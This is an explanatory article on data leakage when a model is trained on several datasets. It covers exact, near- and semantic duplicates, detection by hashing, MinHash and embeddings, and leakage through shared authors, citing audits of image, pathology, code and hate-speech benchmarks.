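# Data leakage in multi-dataset training: keeping training corpora apart from a test set when they share texts, authors or sources

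## What a benchmark score measures and how extra training data can distort it

Data leakage happens when a model receives information in training that it would not have about new data, so that its test score misstates how well it performs. Leakage can occur within a single dataset, but training one model on several public datasets adds another risk. An added dataset may contain copies of the test items, other work by the people who produced those items, or the same items under different labels, even if the teams behind the datasets never had any contact.

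### Splits and scores

A supervised model learns from examples that pair an input with a label, such as a forum post marked as abusive or not. Researchers usually divide these examples into three parts. They fit the model on the training split, use the validation split to choose between versions of the model (for instance, versions trained for different lengths of time), and hold back the test split for the final score. Validation and testing need separate data because a score used to choose a model is no longer reliable evidence of how well that model performs. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a documentation page for a dataset-checking library, explains that a team that repeatedly chooses its next model by the score on one held-out set gradually fits its models to that set, even if nobody looks at the items in it.

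A benchmark adds a fixed metric to the split, and usually a public leaderboard. The score is an average over the test items. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, define the empirical error of a model $f$ as its average error over the $n$ test items:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the metric. Few people care about those particular items. What they want to know is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$, the average error over the whole population that the test items represent. A test score is therefore an estimate of performance on new data of a stated kind. If the test items are English forum posts from one site, the score estimates performance on further posts from that site, and Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that any wider claim (that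 the model is good at spotting abuse in general, say) needs further assumptions.

They give three conditions under which the empirical error is a valid measure of the expected error:

1. The evaluation data are independent of the model, which rules out training on them.
2. The items are independent samples from one distribution.
3. There are enough of them.

The third condition is the easiest to check. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 independent items has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and with 10,000 items it would be about 0.4. A larger test set does not fix a breach of the first condition. If a fifth of the test items are also in the training data, the score does not estimate performance on new data.

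### Why researchers pool datasets, and why the datasets overlap

Labels are expensive and a benchmark's own training split is often small, but other people's datasets for the same or a similar task are free. Training on them can raise scores substantially. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave language models one pass of extra training on about 100,000 examples from the training sets of various multiple-choice benchmarks. This raised older models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by an estimated 8.6 percentage points.

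Pooling datasets can cause leakage because the people who build them often draw on the same sources. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, examined 20 splits from seven popular image datasets. They list 14 of the 20 as coming from the photo site Flickr, and two more as coming from one of the Flickr datasets. Pathology datasets have even fewer sources to draw on. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, traced most training corpora and benchmarks for models that answer questions about tissue slides back to one public repository, The Cancer Genome Atlas. One of those training corpora contains 92.3% of the patients in one test benchmark and every patient in another.

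Dataset builders also copy directly from each other. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports 285 pairs of nearly identical items across separately published English benchmarks, and almost all are word-for-word copies. About 100 of the pairs have one item in GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and the other in ToolQA. A researcher who trained on one benchmark and tested on the other could not tell from the names that they overlap.

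### What counts as leakage

Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined leakage as giving a model information about the prediction target that "should not be legitimately available" to it. This definition depends mostly on what counts as legitimate, which they settled by making the goals of the modelling explicit. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, defined leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target caused by how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. The relationship is absent from the distribution that the scientific claim is about, so a model that exploits it looks better than it is. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) points out that there is still no agreed formal definition. Work on generative AI uses the term "contamination", which *AI Competitions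 Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains as the appearance of evaluation data in training data. Contamination is narrower than leakage, since a training set can reveal a good deal about the test items without containing any of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan write that leakage usually inflates scores. It can also lower them. Ramos and colleagues looked at ImageNet validation images that also occur in the training split under a different label. A standard classifier got 29% of these images right, compared with 80% for the whole validation set.

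Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. They had single studies in mind, so the table below adds a final column showing whether an external corpus (any training dataset other than the benchmark's own training split) can cause each type.

| Type | What goes wrong | Can an external corpus cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The score comes from the training data | Only if the corpus contains the whole test set |
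| Joint pre-processing | Steps such as filling in missing values use the test items too | Only if someone merges all the data before setting the test items aside |
| Joint feature selection | Test items help decide which inputs the model uses | Only in the same way |
| Duplicates | The same item is in the training and the test data | Yes |
| Illegitimate features | An input gives the answer away, such as a blood-pressure drug in a model that predicts high blood pressure | Not by itself |
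| Temporal leakage | A model meant to predict the future learns from data later than the test items | Yes, if the corpus is newer than the test set |
| Non-independence | Training and test items come from the same people or units | Yes |
| Sampling bias | The test set does not represent the population in the claim | No, the fault is in the test set |

Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed published work and found 22 papers, from 17 fields, that documented errors of this sort. These papers covered 294 affected studies, and leakage was among the errors in every field. They also did a case study on predicting civil wars, where complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a decades-old method, by a wide margin. Once they corrected the leakage, the advantage more or less disappeared.

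The count is a poor measure of how common leakage is, because it comes from a search for papers that already reported errors. It is presented as a lower bound. The accompanying running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected studies in 30 fields by May 2024, with 156 of them from a single review of legal research. Rates also vary a lot between reviews. One on satellite imaging found leakage in all 17 studies it examined, while one on neuroimaging found it in 18 of 122.

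### Overlap within a dataset and between datasets

Ramos and colleagues distinguish intra-dataset leakage, where a dataset's own training and test splits overlap, from inter-dataset leakage, where test items appear in another dataset that the model was trained on. Whoever publishes a dataset creates its splits and can check them for overlap, but removing overlap between datasets from different teams is left to the researcher who combines them.

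A clean split within each dataset is weak evidence that the combination is clean. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of human ratings of image captions that researchers built one after another from shared images. Within each collection, the overlap between training and test data ranged from zero to 2.2%. But the Spica training set contained 68.4% of the Polaris test samples, almost always with identical ratings. The papers that introduced scoring models trained on these collections each tested their own model on data that its training set did not duplicate. However, three later papers used Polos, a model trained on Polaris, as a baseline on the Nebula test set, 24.4% of which is in the Polaris training set.

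The training and test splits of a single dataset can also overlap. Ramos and colleagues found identical or nearly identical images in both splits of all five datasets they could check, though the rates were low, at around 3.5% for the ImageNet test set. In their pathology audit, Zhang and colleagues found a much worse case in the WSI-Bench benchmark, where 83.1% of test patients are also in the training split.

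### Similar tasks are not leakage

An external corpus is useful only if it resembles the benchmark in some respects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" for practices that bring training closer to an evaluation without using its items, and they do not regard it as malpractice. A model trained on multiple-choice questions gets better at answering them, including questions it has not seen.

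Their evidence that this differs from memorising test items comes from two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, where a model's answer is the continuation it rates most likely, language models from after November 2023 did no better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers rewrote the same items as multiple-choice questions with the options listed, the newer models did better than the older ones. Memory of the items would be an odd explanation for an advantage that depends on the format, whereas practice with the format easily explains it.

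Training on data for a similar task can still make a comparison between methods unfair. Across 56 models, newer models outscored older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K at equal computation. After all 56 had the same additional training on task data, both gaps shrank to about half a point. So if one team adds an unrelated corpus for a similar task and a rival does not, the first team's higher score may be a good estimate of performance on new data without showing that its method is better. Training both methods on the same data would make the comparison fairer but would not prevent leakage.

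### A worked example: test set T and corpora A to D

Suppose a benchmark score is computed on a held-out target test set T of 1,000 forum posts, each labelled as abusive or not. A researcher wants more training data than the benchmark provides and finds four external corpora for the same task.

- **Corpus A** holds 200 of T's posts, lightly edited, with the same labels. It is suspect because a model can memorise those labels and repeat them for a fifth of T without judging the posts at all.
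- **Corpus B** holds other posts by T's authors. It is suspect because a model can learn to recognise an author's style and guess from that author's record, which is no help with a stranger's post.
- **Corpus C** holds 200 of T's posts that another team relabelled under a different guideline. It is suspect because the model meets test posts in training with answers that may or may not be right by T's rules, so the score can move in either direction.
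- **Corpus D** is unrelated to T: it shares no posts, authors or source with it. Whatever a model learns from D about abusive posts is as available for a new post as for one in T.

The copies in A make the score suspect, but they may not have changed it. A model might ignore them, or might have labelled the same test posts correctly without them, so their effect on the score has to be measured.

### The claim decides how much separation a score needs

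Whether corpus B leaks depends on what the researcher uses the score to claim. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) write that, for medical sensors, the relationship between training and validation data should mimic the relationship between the training data and the data expected in clinical use. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise count non-independence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns a distribution with the same dependence structure.

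The first possible claim is that the model labels *new posts by known authors*. A forum that already has its members' past posts might want this. Training on B then matches how the model would be used, and excluding B could make the score too low. The number of posts per author should also match. If the forum will have five earlier posts per member and B supplies five hundred, the score will probably be too high. A and C must be excluded in any case, since their 200 posts are not new.

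To claim that the model works on posts by *new authors*, the researcher must also exclude B from training. Even that may not be enough, because if the benchmark's own training split contains posts by T's authors, the score still measures performance on known authors, whichever external corpora the researcher excludes.

Medical researchers have disagreed about whether to split data by person or by record. Saeb and colleagues recommended splitting by person, so that nobody has records in both training and test data. Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, agreed that the problem was important but denied that splitting by person fixes it. He read their case as resting on three claims: that the model will always be used on new people, that splitting by person correctly estimates its error on them, and that splitting by record makes the error look too small. The first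 claim holds for a screening test for walk-in patients, but not for a wearable device that learns one patient's habits over months and then makes predictions about that same patient. The second also requires the people in the test data to resemble those the model will later be used on, which splitting by person does not guarantee.

Keeping patients separate does not rule out leakage. WSI-VQA, one of the benchmarks in the pathology audit, has no patient in both its training and test splits, but every institution that supplied test slides also supplied training slides. Laboratories stain and scan tissue in recognisably different ways. Zhang and colleagues count this overlap as leakage because the papers in question claim that their models work in unseen settings. A score on WSI-VQA can support a claim about new patients at the same institutions, but a claim about new hospitals would require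 test slides from other institutions.

A researcher who only wants labels for one fixed archive, and will never run the model on anything else, can let it see every unlabelled post in the archive during training, because there is no new data to make claims about. *Don't Push the Button!* allows that leakage may not be critical in such work. But if the researcher trains on the labels of T and then reports accuracy on T, that accuracy doesn't measure how well the model labels the posts in the archive that nobody has labelled.

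## Near-duplicate inputs: what counts as the same example

In the worked example, corpus A is suspect because it contains lightly edited copies of 200 of T's posts. To find them, a researcher needs a rule for when two inputs count as the same example. The choice of rule can determine whether a corpus looks almost clean or heavily contaminated.

### Exact, near- and semantic duplicates

*Exact duplicates* match character for character or pixel for pixel. *Near-duplicates* differ only in ways that do not change the task, such as formatting, cropping or light editing. *Semantic duplicates* have the same content in different words or form, so comparing strings misses them.

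The first two kinds are common in web text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in the training split of C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, and 61 times in its validation split. They also found that 4.6% of C4's validation documents had near-duplicates in the training split, as did 14.35% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The builders of both datasets had already tried to remove duplicates.

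Many of the near-duplicates in C4 were machine-made pages, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. Two such advertisements are the same example if the task is to recognise advertising, but not if it is to extract the destination.

Semantic duplicates are harder to define. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. This definition includes training problems that are more general than the test problem, which a definition based on shared content would exclude.

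Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, define duplicates by their effect on a given model. They call two texts effective duplicates if the cosine similarity of their gradients is at least $1-\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. They altered 1,000 web texts, for instance by dropping words, changing capitals or translating them, and compared the gradients of the original and altered versions. In weak models, these gradients were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they were consistently more alike. Training on a translated test item could therefore help a small model little on the test but help a large one almost as much as training on an exact copy. The study measured gradients, not test scores, so it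 gives a reason to expect leakage through translations but does not measure that leakage.

### Five hard cases

Paraphrased questions, such as "How many legs do six spiders have?" and "What is the total number of legs on six spiders?", are semantic duplicates because a model that has memorised the answer to one can give it for the other. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which paraphrased benchmark items raised scores but were not detected by a search for shared word sequences. It is hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a small change that reverses the answer, such as an added "not".

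A translation keeps the content of the original but shares almost no strings with it. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small language models on English data plus none, 10%, 50% or all of a benchmark's test items translated into Arabic, then tested them in English. On MMLU, all four models became more accurate with each increase in the share of translated test items. Between training on none of the items and training on all of them, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral, from 33.2% to 43.1% for Llama, from 22.0% to 28.4% for Gemma and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen.

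Some of this may come from practice with the format. No comparison group of models trained on Arabic translations of *other* questions, and Gemma started below the 25% expected from random guessing. On XQuAD, where the model reads a passage and extracts the answer, the results were mixed, and Mistral's score fell sharply at full exposure. For abusive posts, translation may also make the label wrong, because an insult in one language can be harmless in another.

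Consecutive frames of a video are near-duplicates for almost any task. In a frame ten seconds later, the same person may have turned around. The earlier and later frames are still near-duplicates if the task is to name the object in the picture, because the new pose doesn't change the answer, but they are different examples if the task is to estimate the pose. Even frames that no longer match share a camera, a room and the people in it, so they still have a shared source.

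**A maths problem with new numbers.** A test question asks for the price of 12 pens at 3 dollars each, and a training question asks about 15 pens at 4 dollars. The memorised training answer would be wrong on the test, so the questions aren't near-duplicates. They are semantic duplicates by the functional test, because the same multiplication solves both. String matching gets these cases the wrong way round, because it easily flags the pen questions, which share most of their words but have different answers, and misses the spider questions, which have the same answer.

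A long forum thread may quote one of T's posts in full. A model that trains on the thread sees the whole post, even though the two documents are very different. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that most pipelines compare whole documents, although otherwise distinct documents often share quoted passages, templates or code. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by also searching for any run of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that occurs more than once. However, two posts that quote the same news paragraph but comment on it differently should not count as the same example if the label is about the comment.

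### Matching by strings

The method that needs the least computation is to normalise and hash each text. Normalising puts the text into a standard form, for instance in lower case and without punctuation or extra spaces, and a hash function then turns it into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts practically never do, so a program can find exact duplicates by looking up codes in a table. Changing a single word produces an unrelated code, so the method misses texts that are nearly the same but differ by even one word.

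Whether two examples count as the same also depends on which fields are hashed. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, hashes the instruction and output together for ordinary training examples. This makes sense for removing repeats within a training set, but it would miss a test input that appears in the training data with a different output, so a leakage check should hash the input alone.

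Searching for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, finds partial copies. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a current version of this search, used for a family of open language models. The developers indexed hashed 8-grams from 208 benchmarks and looked for matches in every training document. They gave rare n-grams more weight than common ones and required closer matches for short items than for long ones. The highest match rate they found in any data source was 0.026% of documents. They warn that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. Other developers use longer sequences. In nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, the stated lengths ranged from 10 to 20. A long n-gram makes chance matches rare, but a text shorter than n can never match.

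*Jaccard similarity* gives a degree of overlap instead of a yes or no. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of n-grams in two texts, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together. Take a post from T, "Nobody wants you here, so just leave", and an edited copy, "nobody wants you here so PLEASE just leave!!". After normalising, the pairs of neighbouring words (2-grams) are:

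- **Test post:** nobody wants, wants you, you here, here so, so just, just leave (6 pairs)
- **Edited copy:** nobody wants, wants you, you here, here so, so please, please just, just leave (7 pairs)

They share 5 of 8 different pairs (6 + 7 − 5), so the similarity is 5/8 = 0.625. One added word lowers the score by more than a third. With 5-grams, only 1 of 6 matches, and the similarity drops to 0.17.

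The next table compares the same test post with this copy and two other possible training posts.

| Training post, normalised | Shared pairs | Jaccard | Same example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody wants you here so please just leave | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | Yes, a near-duplicate |
| everybody wants you here so just stay | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | No, the meaning is opposite |
| go away we are all sick of you | 0 of 13 | 0 | Arguably a semantic duplicate |

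A threshold of 0.8 misses all three. A threshold of 0.6 works best here, finding only the edited copy. Lowering it to 0.5 adds a false match with a friendly post, and no threshold above zero finds the paraphrase.

Computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair is too slow for a large corpus, because 1,000 test posts and 100 million training documents make 100 billion pairs. *MinHash* avoids most of these comparisons. It hashes every n-gram in a document and keeps the smallest value. Each distinct n-gram in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the two documents' minima match only if that n-gram appears in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of minima, called a signature, and the program compares only documents whose signatures agree on at least one block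 of values.

Lee and colleagues used 5-grams and signatures of 9,000 values, in 450 blocks of 20. A pair with Jaccard similarity $s$ then becomes a candidate with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - s^{20}\right)^{450}.$$

This comes to about 2% at $s = 0.6$, 30% at 0.7, 76% at 0.75 and 99.5% at 0.8, so the blocks act as a fairly sharp threshold. They then computed each candidate pair's edit similarity, which is one minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the length of the longer text, and kept pairs above 0.8. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a newer language model, with hashing first, then MinHash to propose pairs, then edit distance to confirm them.

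Such a pipeline works better for long web pages than for forum posts. The edited post above, with one insertion in eight words, has an edit similarity of 0.875 and would easily pass the final check. But its 5-gram similarity is 0.17, so it has practically no chance of becoming a candidate for that check.

### Matching by embeddings

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained encoder produces for an input. Inputs with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings can match paraphrases, translations and images, which string matching detects poorly or not at all. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a layered check that first looks for exact matches and shared 8-grams, then uses an embedding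 search to look for what they missed.

Choosing a threshold for cosine similarity is harder than for Jaccard, because the score depends on the encoder. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that a fixed cut-off such as 0.95, which existing methods often use, corresponds to very different degrees of similarity under different encoders. Two texts may also score high just because they share a topic. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared programming problems with training texts, fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine below about 0.35 were duplicates. Above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were.

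### Leaked images in seven visual datasets

Ramos and colleagues used embeddings to look for copied images. They classify leakage along three dimensions:

- **Modality:** the training data contain the test image alone, or the image with its label or caption.
- **Coverage:** the overlap is within one dataset or between two.
- **Degree:** the images are identical (hard leakage) or nearly identical (soft leakage).

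They counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 as hard leakage and one from 0.95 up to 0.98 as soft leakage. To test these thresholds, they flipped, rotated, cropped, blurred and recoloured 5,000 photos and searched for the originals. At both thresholds, the search found every unaltered copy and almost no false matches. But it found only 8% of the altered copies at 0.98 and 16% at 0.95. Some of the alterations were drastic, such as inverted colours, so the search may do better on ordinary crops and resizes. Even so, the leakage rates below are probably too low.

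The seven datasets were COCO, Flickr30k, GCC, ImageNet, LAION, OpenImages and TextCaps. To measure overlap between datasets, Ramos and colleagues searched four large training sets for test images. LAION, with about 407 million captioned web images, had the most overlap. It contained identical or nearly identical copies of 10.67% of the OpenImages test images, 9.60% for TextCaps (itself a subset of OpenImages), 4.64% for ImageNet, 4.59% for COCO and 1.81% for Flickr30k. Hard leakage into LAION reached about 3%, and soft leakage ranged from 1.09% to 7.91%. Many of the soft matches show the same person or object in a different pose, like two frames of a video. GCC had the least hard leakage of the four, at under 1% for every test set.

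The rates were lower within single datasets. About 3% of COCO's 2017 validation images had a nearly identical image in the training data. For TextCaps the rate was 0.69%, and there were no exact duplicates.

They also checked whether a model did better on the leaked images. OpenCLIP, an image-and-text model trained on LAION, correctly classified 67.65% of the soft-leaked ImageNet validation images, 60.15% of the hard-leaked ones and 53.54% of those without a detected copy. If copying alone explained the higher accuracy, the model should do at least as well on the hard-leaked images, which are identical copies, as on the soft-leaked ones, which are only similar. Chance may account for part of the difference, since only 271 images were hard-leaked, but the leaked images may also be easier to classify. Leaving out the soft-leaked images lowered the overall score by only 0.64 points.

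### Searching for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems

Spiesberger and colleagues call training on semantic duplicates of test items *soft contamination*, a broader category than the "soft leakage" of nearly identical images. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with a published training corpus. The search covered all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining text, around 260 GB in total.

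The search first embedded the corpus and the benchmark items and collected the closest matches for each item. A language model then judged whether each pair was a duplicate, and a stronger model re-checked the pairs marked as duplicates.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. They found none for MuSR, which consists of generated murder mysteries. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set in the data for one training stage. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

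None of the published filters tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates on its own. Together, they removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the corpus and the judge missed up to 30% of some types of duplicate. But false matches inflate the counts, because an item counts as duplicated if any one of up to 500 candidates matches. With 500 candidates, even a 1% rate of false matches would give an item about five. The second judge should have removed many of these. The MBPP result also depends little on a deep search, since checking only the closest matches already gives about 90%. For CodeForces the same check gives 28%, which makes the 75.9% less certain.

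### What training on the duplicates did to scores

To measure the effect, the researchers split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ranges cover different ways of generating the semantic duplicates.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: duplicated half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: duplicated half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
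|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on mysteries whether or not it had trained on a version of them. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic and sometimes hurt. Training on corpus texts that were close to the test items in embedding space but weren't duplicates gave no substantial gain on any of the three benchmarks, so a similar topic alone doesn't explain the results.

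In a second experiment with a lower dose of duplicates, the researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary training examples, or on the same set with 500 of them replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR items. The duplicates covered one half of the items, with four for each item. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 13 to 17 points higher on the duplicated half than those trained without them, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from a drop in the comparison model's score.

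The paper presents four duplicates in 10,000 examples as a natural rate, but it extrapolates that rate from MBPP to a benchmark with no natural duplicates. The true rate could be much lower, since the search found only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP item among roughly 350 million texts, though it checked only a few hundred candidates for each item.

### Shallow generalisation or ordinary learning?

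Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain *shallow generalisation* when it extends to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They conclude that benchmark scores partly measure this instead of general reasoning. They accept as valid the main objection, that developers may want models that have practised every common task and that such models can be useful even if their generalisation is shallow. But they answer that these developers should say openly that they have given up the strict separation of training and test data. They add that skill at practised tasks may not be equivalent to coping with unfamiliar problems.

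The results on the unduplicated halves seem to me to favour the reply, at least for narrow claims. A model that goes from 66% to 86% on new murder mysteries has become better at murder mysteries of that type, and its score is a fair estimate of how it will do on the next one. A score is misleading when it includes a gain that does not carry over to new items. There was no such gain on MuSR. On MBPP, the two halves differed by about 14 points after training on exact copies, but by only 1.5 after training on semantic duplicates. Training on semantic duplicates is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task.

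The objection that the gains are shallow is stronger against a claim about reasoning in general, but the evidence for it is weak. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, against 24% for guessing. The one for ZebraLogic is a poor match because it asks science questions. MBPP had the best-matched control, another set of Python problems called HumanEval. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the gain extended beyond MBPP. The training examples also included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. With a weaker teacher, the MuSR gains were around 4 to 5 points smaller, so some of the improvement came from the quality of the explanations.

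Much also depends on how broadly one defines a duplicate. Of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, 63.2% had different problem statements that the same algorithm solves, and only 25.2% were close restatements or paraphrases in the same language. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string. Its match is the textbook problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The two become the same problem once one counts each zero as +1 and each one as −1, but noticing that is arguably part of the skill under test. Another match is a one-line function for the volume of a sphere, and it is hard to see how a model could learn to program without seeing code like that. For pairs like these, it makes more sense to limit the claim to familiar kinds of problem than to treat the training data as leaked. A reworded test question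 that comes with its answer is different, because a model can get it right by recalling the answer, which won't help with a new question.

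## Shared authors: the same people behind training and test data

Corpus B shares authors with T but no posts, so a search for duplicates would not flag it. *Shared authorship* means that the same people produced items in both the training and the test data. They may be writers of posts, speakers in recordings or patients in a medical dataset. They may also be annotators, the workers who help build a dataset, if they write the examples themselves.

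### How recognising an author reveals the label

Let $X$ be a post, $A$ its author and $Y$ its label, with $Y=1$ for abusive. An author $a$ can inflate a score without any repeated text if three conditions hold:

1. Both the training data and the test set contain posts by $a$.
2. The text gives the author away, so $P(A=a\mid X)$ is high for $a$'s posts.
3. Most of $a$'s posts have the same label, so $P(Y=1\mid A=a)$ is far from the overall rate $P(Y=1)$.

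A model can then estimate the label without judging what the post says:

$$P(Y=1\mid X)\approx\sum_a P(A=a\mid X)\,P_{\text{train}}(Y=1\mid A=a).$$

If a classifier learns that a pet phrase or odd punctuation goes with the abusive label, the effect is the same as giving it an explicit list of authors.

For corpus B, suppose that 300 of T's 1,000 posts are abusive. Twenty heavy posters wrote 300 of the 1,000 posts, 270 of them abusive. Everyone else wrote the other 700, 30 of them abusive. Suppose also that these authors behave the same way in B. A model that labels every post harmless scores 70%. A model that recognises the twenty heavy posters and labels all their posts abusive and the rest harmless gets 270 + 670 posts right, or 94%. If it recognises them in only half of their posts, it still scores 82%. On posts by strangers with the same share of abuse, it scores 70%.

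The third condition matters as much as the other two. If exactly 30% of each author's posts in T were abusive, knowing the author would not improve on the 70%, however much of their writing B contained.

### Two users in a hate-speech benchmark

The best-known case began with a dataset of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, having labelled them as racist, sexist or neither. Hate speech is rare on social media, so dataset builders look for it where they expect to find it. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review by Yin and Zubiaga (2021), reports that Waseem and Hovy took some of their tweets from "a small number of prolific users".

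By 2018, neural-network methods by Badjatiya and colleagues and by Agrawal and Awekar had reached F1 scores of 93% and 94% on this dataset. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are true cases) and recall (the share of true cases found). The macro-averaged F1 scores below give each class equal weight.

In 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete examined who had written the tweets in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*. They could still download 14,949 tweets by 1,590 users. Eight users had written all the racist tweets, and one of the eight had written 96% of them. Another user had written 44% of the sexist tweets. These two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets, and both appeared in the training and the test data because earlier researchers had split the data by tweet. Arango and colleagues calculated that a classifier that recognised only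 these two users and called everyone else's tweets harmless would reach an F1 of 87%.

Arango and colleagues also found two leaks unrelated to shared authors. Badjatiya and colleagues had learned their word features from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, which put copies of the same tweet in both the training and test sets. The table shows macro F1 after each successive fix.

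| Set-up | Badjatiya method | Agrawal and Awekar method |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Other leaks fixed, split by tweet | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Split by user | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Tweets per user capped, second corpus added, split by user | 78.4 | 75.8 |

Shared authors do not explain the whole drop from the second row to the third. The number of classes also changes, from three to two. Arango and colleagues chose the three user partitions by hand, and in one of them just three people had written practically all the hateful tweets in the training data. A model that has seen only three people's hate speech has little chance of recognising anyone else's, so some of the drop reflects poor training data.

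*You Are What You Tweet* (Chaudhry and Lease, 2020) offers a cleaner comparison. It tests the corrected Badjatiya method on the same tweets with the same classes, splitting the data once by tweet and once by user. On what remained of the Waseem dataset, macro F1 fell from 80.3 to 61.1 when the data was split by user. This 19.2-point drop is still large, but well below the 29 and 45 points in the table. On a dataset by Davidson and colleagues, macro F1 fell only from 69.9 to 68.8. The 1,118 hateful tweets in that dataset came from 566 users, about two each, so there was no prolific author for a model to learn.

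The last row of the table shows Arango and colleagues' remedy. They kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class, which left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. They then added the hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset, under the same cap, for a total of 7,006 tweets. Scores recovered to between 75 and 79, even with no user in both the training and test data.

This result can't be attributed to the cap alone, because the second corpus, the Davidson dataset, also changed the data. It supplied nearly half of the hateful tweets and none of the harmless ones. Any wording or topic that identifies a tweet as coming from that dataset therefore also identifies it as hateful, and splitting by user doesn't remove that clue.

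Arango and colleagues also tested the models on a third dataset, from the SemEval 2019 competition. With the new training data, F1 on hateful tweets rose from 21 to 53 for one method and from 22 to 62 for the other. F1 on harmless tweets fell by more than 20 points for both. The macro averages, which rose from about 47 to 52 and 54, better reflect the overall improvement.

### Annotators who write the test questions

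Paid workers write the questions in many language benchmarks, and a few workers often write most of them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three such datasets using the language model BERT. Two, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions. In the third, MNLI, a worker reads a sentence and writes a second one that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither.

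Telling the model who wrote each example raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, although the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. The model could also often identify the writer from the text. It reached F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, but the scores on MNLI were below 0.5.

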